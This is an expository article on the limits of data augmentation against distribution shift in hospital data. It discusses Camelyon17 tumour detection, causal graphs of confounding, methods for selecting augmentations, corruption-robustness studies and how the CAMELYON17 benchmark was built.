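# The limits of data augmentation against distribution shift in hospital data

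## What is data augmentation expected to fix, and what is the case against relying on it?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, such as a mirrored photograph or a scan with its colours shifted. Each copy keeps the label of its original, and the aim is a model that ignores the kinds of difference the alterations introduce. In medical imaging, developers commonly use it to try to fix models that work at the hospitals where their training data came from but fail elsewhere.

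Tumour detection on microscope slides is a well-studied case. A laboratory stains thin slices of tissue with dyes and scans them, and a detector predicts whether a small square of the scan contains tumour. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% of images from a hospital whose data was held out of training. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) followed the same procedure and reported 96.6% accuracy at the three training hospitals, compared with 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out ones.

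Koh and colleagues point out that comparing scores on different images cannot separate a true loss of performance from harder slides at the new hospital. Their result at the held-out hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The drops are still large, and the 2026 detector's training already included one augmentation, random flips. A flipped slide keeps the colours of the laboratory that stained it, so flips had no obvious way to prepare the detector for a different laboratory.

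### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. With X for the input (here an image) and Y for the label, the probability of a given pair factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The standard kinds of shift are defined by which probability distribution changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when two hospitals' scanners render the same slide in different colours. In label shift, P(Y) changes, as when a disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's but looks the same in both. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when pathologists at two hospitals grade the same tissue differently. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, add class-conditional shift, in which P(X | Y) changes.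 For instance, tumour cells from early-stage patients can look quite unlike those from late-stage patients.

These categories describe a symptom without identifying its cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A model that predicts sepsis fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there and try a standard correction, giving some training examples more weight. It barely helps, because the second hospital's monitoring equipment produces different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the measurements fixes the problem.

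Butler and colleagues also think that several kinds of shift usually occur together in healthcare. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, hospitals can differ in staining, tissue fixation, section thickness, scanners and patient populations all at once, which may partly explain this.

### How a model comes to depend on the hospital

A group of data collected under the same conditions is an environment (many papers write "domain"). Here an environment is usually one hospital. Plain training pools the environments and minimises the average error over the pool, a procedure that papers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, write the quantity to minimise as

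$$\sum_{e}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D^e} \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

where D^e is the data from environment e, f is the model and ℓ measures the error on one example. The sum treats an example the same way whichever hospital it came from. Any feature that lowers the total is therefore useful to the model, including a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Butler and colleagues describe one in skin-cancer images: dermatologists draw marks around suspicious areas, so the marks predict malignancy, but marking habits differ between institutions.

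We can divide an input into content, which bears on the label, and style, which depends on how someone collected the data. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and Gresele, 2021) instead defines content as whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged and style as whatever it may change. An ideal augmentation would make the two definitions coincide.

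Augmentation is hard to design for real hospital data because some features that vary between hospitals are worth keeping. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) gives the example of cancer stage in Camelyon17. Stage reflects the size and number of lymph-node tumours, and it correlates with visible tumour features that help a model detect them. An augmentation that scrambled everything that differs between hospitals would remove those features too.

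### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. A simple one for the tumour detector has five nodes and two chains of arrows:

- patient population → hospital → stain → image
- patient population → disease → image

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain how to read such diagrams. An arrow from A to B means that changing A while holding everything else constant would change the likelihood of B. For example, changing the dyes would change the image, but editing the image would not change the dyes. A missing arrow is also a strong assumption. This graph has no arrow from patient population to image, so it assumes that age and other illnesses affect the look of the tissue only through the disease, which is probably too simple.

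Correlations can pass along a path in the graph whichever way the arrows point. They pass through a mediator, such as the stain between hospital and image, and through a common cause. For example, patient population affects both which hospital a person attends and which diseases that person has, so hospital and disease correlate although neither causes the other. A collider, a node that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path unless one conditions on it. The image is a collider between stain and disease.

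But there is another route from stain to disease, back through the hospital to the patient population and forward again. It contains no collider, so it is open. In the training data the colour of the dye may then predict cancer, although no dye gives anyone cancer. When nobody has recorded the patient population, it is a hidden confounder: an unrecorded cause of two variables that makes them correlate. (Castro and colleagues would normally draw the hospital as a starting point, with an arrow from hospital to patient population. The route stays open either way.)

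Hidden confounders also produce a shift of their own. Reddy and colleagues start from the identity

$$P(X) = \sum_{U} P(U)\,P(X \mid U)$$

where U is the confounder. Suppose that U is age group and that, within each age group, images and disease relate to each other in exactly the same way everywhere. If one hospital has more old patients, P(U) differs, and P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) can all differ with it. Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift. It can look like covariate, label and concept shift at the same time.

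Castro and colleagues define an intervention as a forced change to one node, which removes the arrows into that node and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Recolouring slides at random imitates an intervention on the stain. It removes the arrow from hospital to stain, and so closes the open route from stain to disease, but it does not change the effect of the patient population on disease.

### Two different uses of augmentation

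Augmentation is popular in large part because it reduces overfitting. A large model with limited data tends to fit accidents of its particular training examples, and augmentation counters this even when the test data closely resemble the training data. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) recounts the classical result that adding random noise to the inputs is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a standard mathematical penalty on overly complicated fits. Reducing overfitting is a separate task from preparing a model for data that look different, such as those from a new hospital, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

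In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on everyday photographs, with and without augmentation, and calculated how many extra real images would have produced the same gain. For a model trained on 50,000 images, TrivialAug, which picks at random from 14 common photographic and geometric edits, helped as much as about 100,000 extra real images. This benefit shrank quickly as the real dataset grew. Mirroring helped less at first but continued to help up to about 350,000 images.

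On a test set of artificially corrupted photographs, however, the strong edits helped more than any number of additional clean images. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the edits widening the range of the training data until it includes the test data. This supports using augmentation when the edits can cover the way the test data differ. Photographic edits can plausibly cover photographic corruptions, but whether they can cover data from another hospital depends on what differs there.

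Data augmentation cannot address some differences between hospitals. Castro and colleagues note that label-preserving copies give a model more information about P(X | Y), how each class can look, but none about P(Y), how common each class is. For example, recolouring images gives the model no information about whether cancer is more common at a new hospital.

### The argument of Carvalho and colleagues

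*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rival to augmentation called an invariance penalty. This is a term in the training loss that penalizes differences between environments in a model's representations (its internal summaries of the inputs). An appendix to the paper gives a short, four-part argument against relying on augmentation.

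**The developer must know that the shift exists.** Carvalho and colleagues grant that this is feasible when the shift affects an easily identified attribute, such as the colour of a digit, but they describe real shifts as "complex transformations that are almost impossible to identify". *ROBUST-WT* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical scans, similarly warns that the range of possible new settings is vast and that augmentations designed without knowledge of the target may miss what is peculiar to it. This knowledge is not strictly necessary, though. Geiping and colleagues got their gains on corrupted photographs from a general-purpose set of edits. A developer who hasn't diagnosed the shift can still benefit if the edits happen to cover it, but has no reason to expect that they will.

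**The developer must be able to simulate the shift.** Carvalho and colleagues write that the staining differences between hospitals in Camelyon17 are easy to see, and that a developer could even simulate them. But a change of hospital also changes the patient population, and with it several confounders, such as age group or the patients' other illnesses, which they call "impossible to know without further annotation and unfeasible to simulate".

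The example is plausible, but Carvalho and colleagues do not measure how the patients at the five hospitals differ, or how much of the detector's lost accuracy comes from differences in patients and how much from differences in stain. If nearly all of the loss came from stain, the objection would be correct in principle but would matter little on this dataset.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the two do not always occur together. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to outline tumours on 20,270 slide images from 4,305 patients. It performed well on outside groups of patients whose surgeons had removed the tumour in one piece, averaging 82% to 94% overlap with the pathologists' outlines. When the team scanned one group's slides on five different scanners, the averages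 stayed between 82.9% and 84.6%.

In a group with early-stage bladder cancer, however, the model marked no tumour in 108 of 332 scans, although all 332 contained tumour. Bladder cancer was absent from the training data, but so was breast cancer, on which the model did well. Skrede and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to small, early-stage tumour samples, a problem that more colour variation is unlikely to have fixed. The surgical technique that produced the fragments also differed, so the failure can't be clearly attributed to a change in patient population.

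**Even a good simulation does not guarantee invariance.** Carvalho and colleagues count a representation Z as invariant under a change of environment when

$$p^{do(E=e)}(Z) = p^{do(E=e')}(Z)$$

for any two environments e and e′, where do(E = e) stands for an intervention that sets the environment to e. Training on altered copies imposes no such equation. It enlarges the pool of examples, in the hope that the model absorbs the simulated variation. *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that hope: standard augmentation methods waste part of their potential because models overfit the augmented examples themselves.

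Two things weaken this objection. First, guarantees do exist under suitable conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that training on pairs of altered views can isolate the content of an image, and the most important condition is that the alterations leave the content unchanged. Second, an invariance penalty does not guarantee accuracy. When Koh and colleagues tried two such penalties on Camelyon17, accuracy at the held-out hospital was 59.5% and 64.2%, compared with 70.3% for plain training. The runs varied too much to rank the methods with confidence, but neither penalty showed any sign of improving accuracy.

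**Augmentation may still help in training across several environments.** Carvalho and colleagues suggest combining it with a penalty like theirs. Altered copies could add examples to an environment that has few, or serve as an additional environment, so that the penalty has more differences to act on. They say the combination would ease augmentation's lack of a guarantee of invariance, because the penalty pushes for invariance directly. Developers would still need to know the shift and be able to simulate it. For example, slides recoloured to represent another hospital still come from the same patients.

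## Why must an augmentation match the shift?

When a developer has to simulate a shift, editing an image should have the same effect as really changing one of the image's causes. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) formalize this standard in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. An augmentation that meets it is a simulated intervention.

### The condition

Their causal graph has almost the same shape as the one for the tumour detector. A hidden confounder c affects both the environment d and the label y. The environment causes the style features h_d, the label causes the content features h_y, and together these features produce the image x:

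- c → d → h_d → x
- c → y → h_y → x

For the detector, c could be the patient population, d the hospital and h_d the colour of the stain. Then y is whether the tissue contains tumour, and h_y is what tumour looks like under the microscope.

An intervention on h_d would end the correlation between style and label that c creates. A laboratory could in principle restain every piece of tissue with a randomly chosen dye, but this is rarely practical. Editing the images is a valid substitute when

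$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(do(h_d),\, h_y\big)$$

Here f is the process that turns style and content into an image, and aug is the augmentation. The term do(h_d) means setting the style to a value that doesn't depend on the environment. The left side is an edited image, and the right side is the image the same content would have produced if someone had changed the style before making the image. For stain, the condition requires a recoloured slide to look like the same tissue stained with a different dye.

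Rotation is an example that satisfies the condition. Suppose that the environments differ only in the angle θ at which objects appear. Turning a finished picture by an angle ε gives the same picture as turning the object by ε before photographing it, so

$$\mathrm{aug}_\varepsilon\big(f(\theta, h_y)\big) = f(\theta + \varepsilon,\, h_y)$$

If ε is equally likely to be any angle from 0° to 360°, then θ + ε is too, whatever θ was, so the angle no longer carries information about the environment.

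The amount of rotation matters as well. Suppose one environment shows objects at 0° and another at 60°, and the augmentation turns each picture by at most 10° either way. The angles run from −10° to 10° in the first environment and from 50° to 70° in the second. Because these ranges don't overlap, a model can still tell the environments apart perfectly, even though the developer chose the right kind of edit.

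Rotation also works well because rotations form a group, meaning that any two combine into another rotation and any rotation can be undone by another. Many differences between hospitals lack this property. For example, blurring can make sharp scans resemble those from a worse scanner, but more blurring can't make a blurred scan sharp.

Finally, the edit must not change h_y. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so full rotation can break this condition for digits. Rotation is harmless for a small square of lymph-node tissue, which has no right way up.

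### Choosing augmentations by experiment

The condition refers to features that nobody observes directly, so a developer can't simply check it. Ilse and colleagues propose an indirect test:

1. Draw up a list of candidate augmentations that should leave the content intact.
2. Apply one candidate to the images from the training environments, and train a classifier to guess which environment each image came from.
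3. Record how often the classifier guesses correctly, and repeat with every other candidate.
4. Keep the candidates under which it guesses worst, and use them to train the model for the real task.

A classifier should predict an image's environment poorly when the augmentation has destroyed the style features that identify it. It is essential to check first that the augmentation preserves the content, because turning every image black would make the environment impossible to predict but would also erase the content.

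They tried the procedure on three image collections. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by a different angle in each environment. In coloured MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label during training but is misleading at test time. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The table compares the selected augmentations with the whole list applied together, and also gives the accuracy of the classifier that predicts the environment.

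| Dataset | Accuracy with selected augmentations | Accuracy with all augmentations | How often the classifier guessed the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.9% | 70.5% | 64.7% under the best candidate, 89–99% under the others |
| Coloured MNIST | 74.1% | 65.4% | about 50% under every candidate |
| PACS | 74.9% | 58.8% | about 96% under every candidate |

On all three, using every available augmentation did much worse than using a few. The extra edits plausibly damaged content or made the task harder without removing any relevant style.

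The evidence for the selection procedure itself is weaker. One candidate clearly stood out on rotated MNIST, but on the other two datasets the choice depended on tiny differences in the classifier's accuracy. The PACS result also fits the theory poorly, because the classifier could still identify the environment almost every time under the selected augmentations. The augmentations evidently helped, but they can't have done so by removing all the style that distinguishes a photograph from a sketch.

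Coloured MNIST shows a different weakness. The procedure looks for features that differ between environments. If two environments contain the same mix of red and green digits, colour does not reveal the environment, even when it predicts the label in both. The same could happen with hospital data. If all the training hospitals use the same model of scanner, the classifier has no scanner differences to detect, and the procedure has no basis for selecting an augmentation that would prepare the model for another scanner.

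Ilse and colleagues also used synthetic data to test how many style dimensions augmentation has to cover. The data had five style dimensions, and they augmented different numbers of them. Augmentation beat plain training only when it covered at least three. This makes sense if the dimensions carry overlapping information about the environment, because a model that can no longer use one can rely on another. The threshold of three is specific to this simulation, but in hospital data too, randomising one visible difference between hospitals may achieve little if several others remain. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that on real data one usually can't check whether the augmentations have covered all the style features.

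### Knowing a shift and being able to simulate it

Knowing of a shift and being able to simulate it are separate requirements, and hospital data can meet either one without the other.

| | An image edit can simulate the shift | No image edit can simulate the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer knows of the shift** | The new hospital's laboratory uses a darker stain, and the developer has seen some of its slides. Recolouring the training slides can prepare the model. | The new hospital treats much older patients, and the developer has the age statistics. Editing slides from younger patients does not turn them into slides from older ones. |
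| **The developer does not know of the shift** | The new hospital's software compresses its scans more heavily, and nobody has mentioned it. A broad set of edits may happen to include compression. | The new hospital receives referrals for an unusual form of the disease, and nobody has recorded this. Augmentation can help only by making the model sturdier in general. |

A few sample scans from the new hospital might be enough to reveal the unreported compression and suggest which edit to use. The developer already knows about the older patients, but needs different data or a different method to account for them.

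Disagreement about augmentation mostly concerns shifts that an edit could simulate but that the developer doesn't know about. If models trained on one kind of alteration also cope with others, the developer can choose a broad set of edits without first identifying the shift. Most of the evidence on this comes from everyday photographs.

### Do models transfer what they learn from one corruption to another?

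In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog and car. A network trained on one distortion outperformed people on that distortion but often did not improve on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, still performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

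Training on a wider variety of images did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on eight types of image, but not on one particular type of noise, scored only 11% to 14% on that noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions might not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

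Later work contradicted the strongest interpretation of this result. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise generalised "surprisingly well to unseen corruptions". This training matched the best previous results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, to photographs.

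*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) combined two broad augmentation schemes. AugMix blends several randomly edited copies of an image with the original, and DeepAugment passes images through an image-processing network while altering the network's internal workings. Together they improved robustness on the ImageNet-C benchmark more than training on 1,000 times as many labelled images did, although neither scheme included the benchmark's corruptions.

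Two edits with different names can produce similar pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, illustrated this with motion blur. Models trained on geometric edits did much better on blurred images than a model trained on clean ones, while models trained on colour edits showed no gain. None of the models had trained on motion blur, but the geometric scheme overlaid shifted copies of the same picture, which looks like blur.

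To measure such resemblances, they recorded how each edit changes a neural network's internal features, averaged over many images. Writing φ for this average change, the distance between a set of augmentations A and a type of corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\lVert \varphi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[\varphi(c)] \big\rVert$$

The measure is the distance from the typical corruption to the single closest augmentation. It uses the minimum because a few similar training examples are often enough to keep error low. When the training set mixed images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

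They then trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, models whose augmentations were closer to the corruption tended strongly to make fewer errors on it (a rank correlation above 0.6).

Mintun and colleagues also built a new benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted its severity so that a model with only default augmentation had about the same error rate on both benchmarks. If the robustness schemes had produced general robustness, they should have kept their full advantage on the new benchmark. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

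| Training scheme | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage. AugMix kept more than half, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix still cut the error by more than nine percentage points. Robustness therefore transfers partially between corruptions, and it transfers better with broad schemes than with narrow ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a broad scheme is more likely to contain something similar to any given corruption.

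Scores on the standard benchmarks have continued to rise. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the test. They trained on computer-generated pictures redrawn in different artistic styles. This approach worked well with some standard augmentation methods, including TrivialAugment, but not with others. CIFAR-10-C uses a fixed list of corruptions, so a high score does not show how well a model will handle dissimilar ones.

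Even a matching augmentation may not make a model fully robust. *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation* tested models trained with AugMix on the same distortions used in training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy was 71.2% on clean images, 65.4% on images distorted at the training severity, and 61.4% at a somewhat higher severity. Some of this drop may only reflect lost detail, since a distorted picture can be harder for anyone to recognise.

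These experiments only partly apply to hospital data. In a typical corruption benchmark, the training images are clean and the corruption is unrelated to the label. The model has to cope with an unfamiliar appearance, and a few training examples that resemble the new images are often enough. In the graph of Ilse and colleagues, style also predicts the label during training. Recolouring a few slides would leave that correlation mostly intact, because the model could still use stain colour to predict the label on all the others.

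### Why might an untargeted augmentation help?

One explanation of why augmentation helps does not require the augmentation to resemble the shift. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) start from the idea that slightly changing a model's input can have the same effect on its output as slightly changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that keeps its error low on all slightly altered copies of an image should therefore keep it low when its parameters change a little. Researchers call such a solution a flat minimum, and earlier theory links flat minima to better performance on new data.

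The argument assumes that the augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produced many images that close, while DeepAugment and StyleAug, which redraws pictures in other styles, produced essentially none. Yoo and Yoon report that augmentations that cover the images near the original well tend to improve robustness most consistently across different kinds of shift.

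Their main theorem limits the error on new data roughly as follows:

$$\text{error on new data} \;<\; \text{error on augmented training data} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(D, T) \;+\; \text{complexity term}$$

Wider coverage around each image reduces the complexity term. Augmentation doesn't change the middle term, half of Div, which measures how far the original training distribution D is from the new distribution T. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to any one set of outcomes. If two hospitals' images are so different that a classifier could always tell them apart, this term equals 1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the theorem then puts no useful limit on the error. The theorem gives a reason to expect some general benefit from untargeted augmentation, but it can't show that the benefit is large enough for a very different hospital.

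The broadest experimental evidence for untargeted augmentation comes from Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and trained more than 100,000 models. None of the methods used information about the test distribution. Simple augmentation schemes, including AugMix and RandAugment, performed best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for distribution shift. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others.

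This is substantial evidence that a developer doesn't always have to diagnose the shift, but its relevance to hospitals is limited. Five of the eight datasets, including ones of simple geometric shapes and celebrity photographs, had 33 constructed shifts each and so supplied 165 of the 168 pairs. The other three pairs came from Camelyon17, a wildlife-camera dataset and a satellite dataset. A method could therefore come first overall and still do badly on tumour detection.

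### Noise on chest X-rays from new hospitals

Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, tested a simple augmentation on medical images from sources absent from training. Their model distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained only its final part on 509 X-rays from two Spanish collections, adding four common types of noise at random. They then tested the model on 849 images from four other collections, in the United States and Germany, and repeated the experiment with 31 random seeds.

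On the external images, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.879. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) These are useful gains from a method that required no data from the new hospitals.

Performance worsened on new images from the original Spanish collections. AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.858, and specificity, the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, fell from 77.8% to 72.5%. Specificity rose slightly on the external images, so the difference between internal and external specificity grew from 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The internal results are less certain because that test set had only 97 images.

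A more serious problem is that every COVID-19 image in the training data came from one collection and every pneumonia image from the other. A model could do well in training by recognising the collection and ignoring the lungs. The noise may have helped by hiding traces of how each collection's images were processed. If so, it worked because it matched an important part of the shift, even though nobody had identified that part beforehand. Mai and Hall did not test this explanation directly. They had chosen noise because it varies between scanners and hospitals, so the method was at least partly targeted.

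The external test has the same flaw, since each of its four collections also supplied only one class. The model's decisions carried over to these new collections, but the test can't fully separate recognising disease from recognising how a collection processed its images.

Mai and Hall then trained on three other pairs of collections, in which the two classes came from unrelated medical networks. Noise still improved external performance, but a large gap between internal and external results remained. They suggest that ordinary noise may not be enough to stop a model from relying on differences between the training collections when those differences are large.

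### Letting another model find the shift

In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) generate augmentations for a shift that the developer has not identified. They train a small "student" model with the help of a large "teacher" model, a process called knowledge distillation. In one experiment, the student classified celebrity photographs as male or female. The training set contained only young blond women and older men who were not blond, so the student could rely on age or hair colour. The test set contained every combination of sex, age and hair colour.

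Their method, ConfiG, uses an image generator to edit training pictures. It searches for an edited picture x̃ that minimises

$$s_y(\tilde{x})^2 + \big(1 - t_y(\tilde{x})\big)^2$$

where s_y and t_y are the confidence of the student and the teacher in the intended label y. The sum is small when the teacher is sure of the label and the student gives it little probability. A typical result might be a young blond man whom the student mistakes for a woman. Adding such pictures to the training set makes hair colour and age less useful to the student.

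This resembles the condition of Ilse and colleagues. High confidence from the teacher suggests that the content still fits the label, while low confidence from the student suggests that the edit has changed a style feature the student relies on, even if the developer has not named that feature.

Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 53.4% to 88.2% for celebrity photographs and from 13.0% to 39.5% on SpuCo Birds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. Ordinary augmentation did almost as well on SpuCo Birds without any generated pictures. Stronger random crops and flips combined with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, reached 37.2%, and adding ConfiG raised this to 51.6%.

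ConfiG depends on a teacher that is already robust to the shift, so a developer can use it without knowing the shift only because the teacher's training has covered it. The main teacher, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, scored 91.9% on its worst group of celebrity photographs and 93.8% on its worst group of birds. When Popp and colleagues used weaker teachers, the students did less well, although ConfiG still improved on training with real images alone.

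For everyday photographs, models trained on huge collections of web images can often serve as the teacher. For hospital data, the teacher would already have to recognise the disease reliably under the new hospital's conditions. Popp and colleagues did not test their method on medical images.

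## What differs between the hospitals in Camelyon17?

Whether an augmentation can match the shift between hospitals depends on how the hospitals differ. In Camelyon17, differences in staining are easy to see, but differences between the patients are much harder to establish, partly because of how researchers selected and grouped the slides.

### How Koh and colleagues built the benchmark

The slides come from CAMELYON17, a 2017 competition in detecting breast cancer that has spread. Breast cancer typically spreads first to the lymph nodes under the arm. Surgeons remove the nodes that the tumour drains into, and pathologists search them for metastases, the new tumours formed when cancer spreads. *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* (Bándi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition's 1,000 slides, which came from five medical centres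 in the Netherlands. A pathologist outlined the tumours in detail on only 50 of them, ten from each centre.

Koh and colleagues built their benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS, by cutting those 50 slides into about 450,000 small squares, or patches. The competition had included all five hospitals in both its training and test data, but Koh and colleagues used different hospitals for training and testing.

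| Purpose | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Checking accuracy at the training hospitals | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation (choosing settings and when to stop training) | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The test hospital was chosen because its patches looked the most different from those of the other hospitals, so the visual shift is probably larger than a developer would see at a typical new hospital.

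A patch is 96 pixels wide, or a little under a tenth of a millimetre of tissue. Its label depends only on the central square of 32 by 32 pixels. The patch counts as tumour if the pathologist's outline covers even one pixel of that square. It counts as normal if the square contains no tumour and at least 20% of it is normal tissue, even if there is tumour around the patch's edge. Koh and colleagues discarded patches that met neither condition.

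For each hospital, the dataset contains nearly all the tumour patches and an equal number of randomly drawn normal patches. As a result, slides with large tumours supply far more patches than slides with small ones. The ten slides from the test hospital yielded 2.4 times as many patches as the ten from the validation hospital, so they must have contained roughly 2.4 times as much outlined tumour.

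### What varies, and what is on record

All five hospitals stained their slides with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. The shades still vary between hospitals because laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently.

The scanner differs between only some of the hospitals. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) report in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* that one scanner at Radboud University Medical Center digitised the slides from three of the five centres. The other two centres used their own scanners, each of a different make.

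The patients may differ too, but the dataset contains little information about them. It gives each slide's hospital. For the competition's training slides, it also gives the size category of the largest metastasis and a cancer stage for each "patient". *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* notes that no information was available on the type of the original breast tumour. The description by Litjens and colleagues doesn't list age or other illnesses, the two confounders Carvalho and colleagues named.

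CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set* states that the tumour outlines also do not cover all isolated tumour cells, the smallest deposits of cancer, so some patches labelled "normal" may contain a few cancer cells.

### Do the cancer stages show that the patients differ?

The best apparent evidence of a difference between patients is their pN stage, which describes how far cancer has spread into the lymph nodes. The "p" means that a pathologist determined it by examining tissue, and the "N" stands for nodes. The competition used a simplified version with five stages:

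- **pN0:** no tumour cells in the nodes.
- **pN0(i+):** only isolated tumour cells, in clusters of up to about 0.2 mm.
- **pN1mi:** metastases between about 0.2 mm and 2 mm, but none larger.
- **pN1:** cancer in one to three nodes, with at least one metastasis over 2 mm.
- **pN2:** cancer in four to nine nodes, with at least one metastasis over 2 mm.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* reports that most patients at training hospitals 1 and 2 had pN1 cancer, while nearly half of those at hospital 3 had pN2. The paper attributes this to the hospitals serving different populations. If this were correct, the benchmark would contain a clear shift in patient population.

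Each "patient" in CAMELYON17 is an artificial one, made by grouping five slides from different people at the same hospital and treating them as five lymph nodes from one person. Bándi and colleagues did this to make the mix of stages comparable between hospitals, because they explain that it is almost impossible to find a roughly even spread of stages at several hospitals. A pN stage in this dataset therefore describes a group of slides rather than a real person.

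The choice of slides was not a random sample of each hospital's patients either. Most of these lymph nodes contain no cancer, so Litjens and colleagues sampled separately from each size category of metastasis to get enough examples of all of them. They also published the number of artificial patients at each stage in the competition's training data:

| Hospital | pN0 | pN0(i+) | pN1mi | pN1 | pN2 |
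|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canisius-Wilhelmina | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| LabPON | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Rijnstate | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Radboud | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Utrecht | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No hospital has more than three pN2 patients out of 20, far from "nearly half". *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* may have counted something else, such as the patients behind the 50 outlined slides, or individual patches. Counting patches would give extra weight to advanced stages, because larger tumours supply more patches. In either case, the differences between hospitals would partly reflect which slides the organisers picked, grouped and outlined.

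Real differences between the hospitals' patients could still have affected the slides. But the stages can't be used to measure those differences, because the organisers grouped the slides specifically to even out the stages.

### The original results

Koh and colleagues compared plain training with three methods that use the hospital labels during training:

- **CORAL** penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the model's internal features.
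- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs from one hospital to another.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error at whichever training hospital currently has the highest error.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | Training hospitals |
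|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

None of the three methods beat plain training at the test hospital. For CORAL and IRM, Koh and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the one with the best accuracy at the validation hospital. This was the weakest penalty in both cases, so the table shows only the effect of mild penalties.

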